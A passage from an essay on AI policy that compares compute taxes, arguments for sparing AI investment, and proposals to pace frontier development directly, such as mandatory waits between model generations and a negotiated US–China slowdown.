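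Better algorithms weaken a compute tax too. Irwin and colleagues point out that a developer that produces the same output with half the operations pays half the tax. The tax also gives developers a reason to look for such savings. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports had the same effect in China, where the developer DeepSeek came close to frontier performance at a fraction of the usual cost. A tax on all R&D compute, unlike one on final training runs alone, would at least make the search for savings more expensive.

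Calero sees some benefit in this weakening, because it lets developers use part of the overhang gradually. A legislature that wanted a steady slowdown could raise the rate each year, but it would have to guess how fast the rewards were growing. Growing rewards do not weaken a cap, but better algorithms do, because they let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations.

### The case for leaving investment alone

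Many economists who study AI taxes want to avoid slowing development. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would tax AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a chatbot for home use, and exempt those that businesses use, such as the same model in a drug company's laboratory. They compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Compute goes into making many other products, so taxing it would make them more expensive and discourage investment that could make people richer.

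Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis. The case for sparing investment is standard in public finance and strong if the aim is to raise revenue. But Korinek and Lockwood say in their longer chapter that they did not analyse taxes meant to steer AI or reduce its risk to human survival. They count lost AI investment as a drawback of taxation, while supporters of a slowdown want less investment.

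Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model supports a tax of only about 4% a year, even if AI systems come to own most of the economy's capital and reinvest its earnings. They choose the rate to balance what people consume now against what they could consume later, so the capital can keep growing.

Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) argues that the tax would raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and that workers would bear part of it through lower wages. It adds that the tax would raise little revenue and that computing could move to Canada or the Gulf. It also suggests that compute might deserve a subsidy, because developers learn from one another's work. But it accepts that a compute tax would slow automation, and it quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who called the tax a "sensible policy lever" for that purpose.

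The damage to useful work is a serious objection to a tax meant to slow AI, though low revenue is not. Taxing only R&D compute would reduce that damage, because a hospital could go on using today's models without paying more, though it would wait longer for better ones. Calero opposes a ban on new data centres for a similar reason, since it would restrict ordinary use as much as research. The newsletter also warns that companies would relabel their computing to avoid the tax, and this objection is harder to answer.

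### Slowing down without a tax

Several plans from 2026 would limit the pace of development directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

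Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before AI becomes extremely powerful. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 90 days would add almost 18 months. The real delay would be shorter because developers could continue research with older models during each wait. Still, the length of a compulsory wait would not depend on how much money a developer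 expected to make, which is an advantage over any tax.

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040* recommends a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would do this through a verified slowdown, and AI companies would disclose almost everything except the trained models, according to Axios' *First look*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

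Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a slowdown in the United States can achieve much unless China slows down too. The same question applies to any American tax or cap.

A long agreement would also need rules for changing the limits. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but contains no procedures for making decisions. Calero's plan also leaves open who would set the tax and the caps. He suggests limits that tighten automatically when AI passes agreed thresholds, or a schedule fixed in advance that officials could override.
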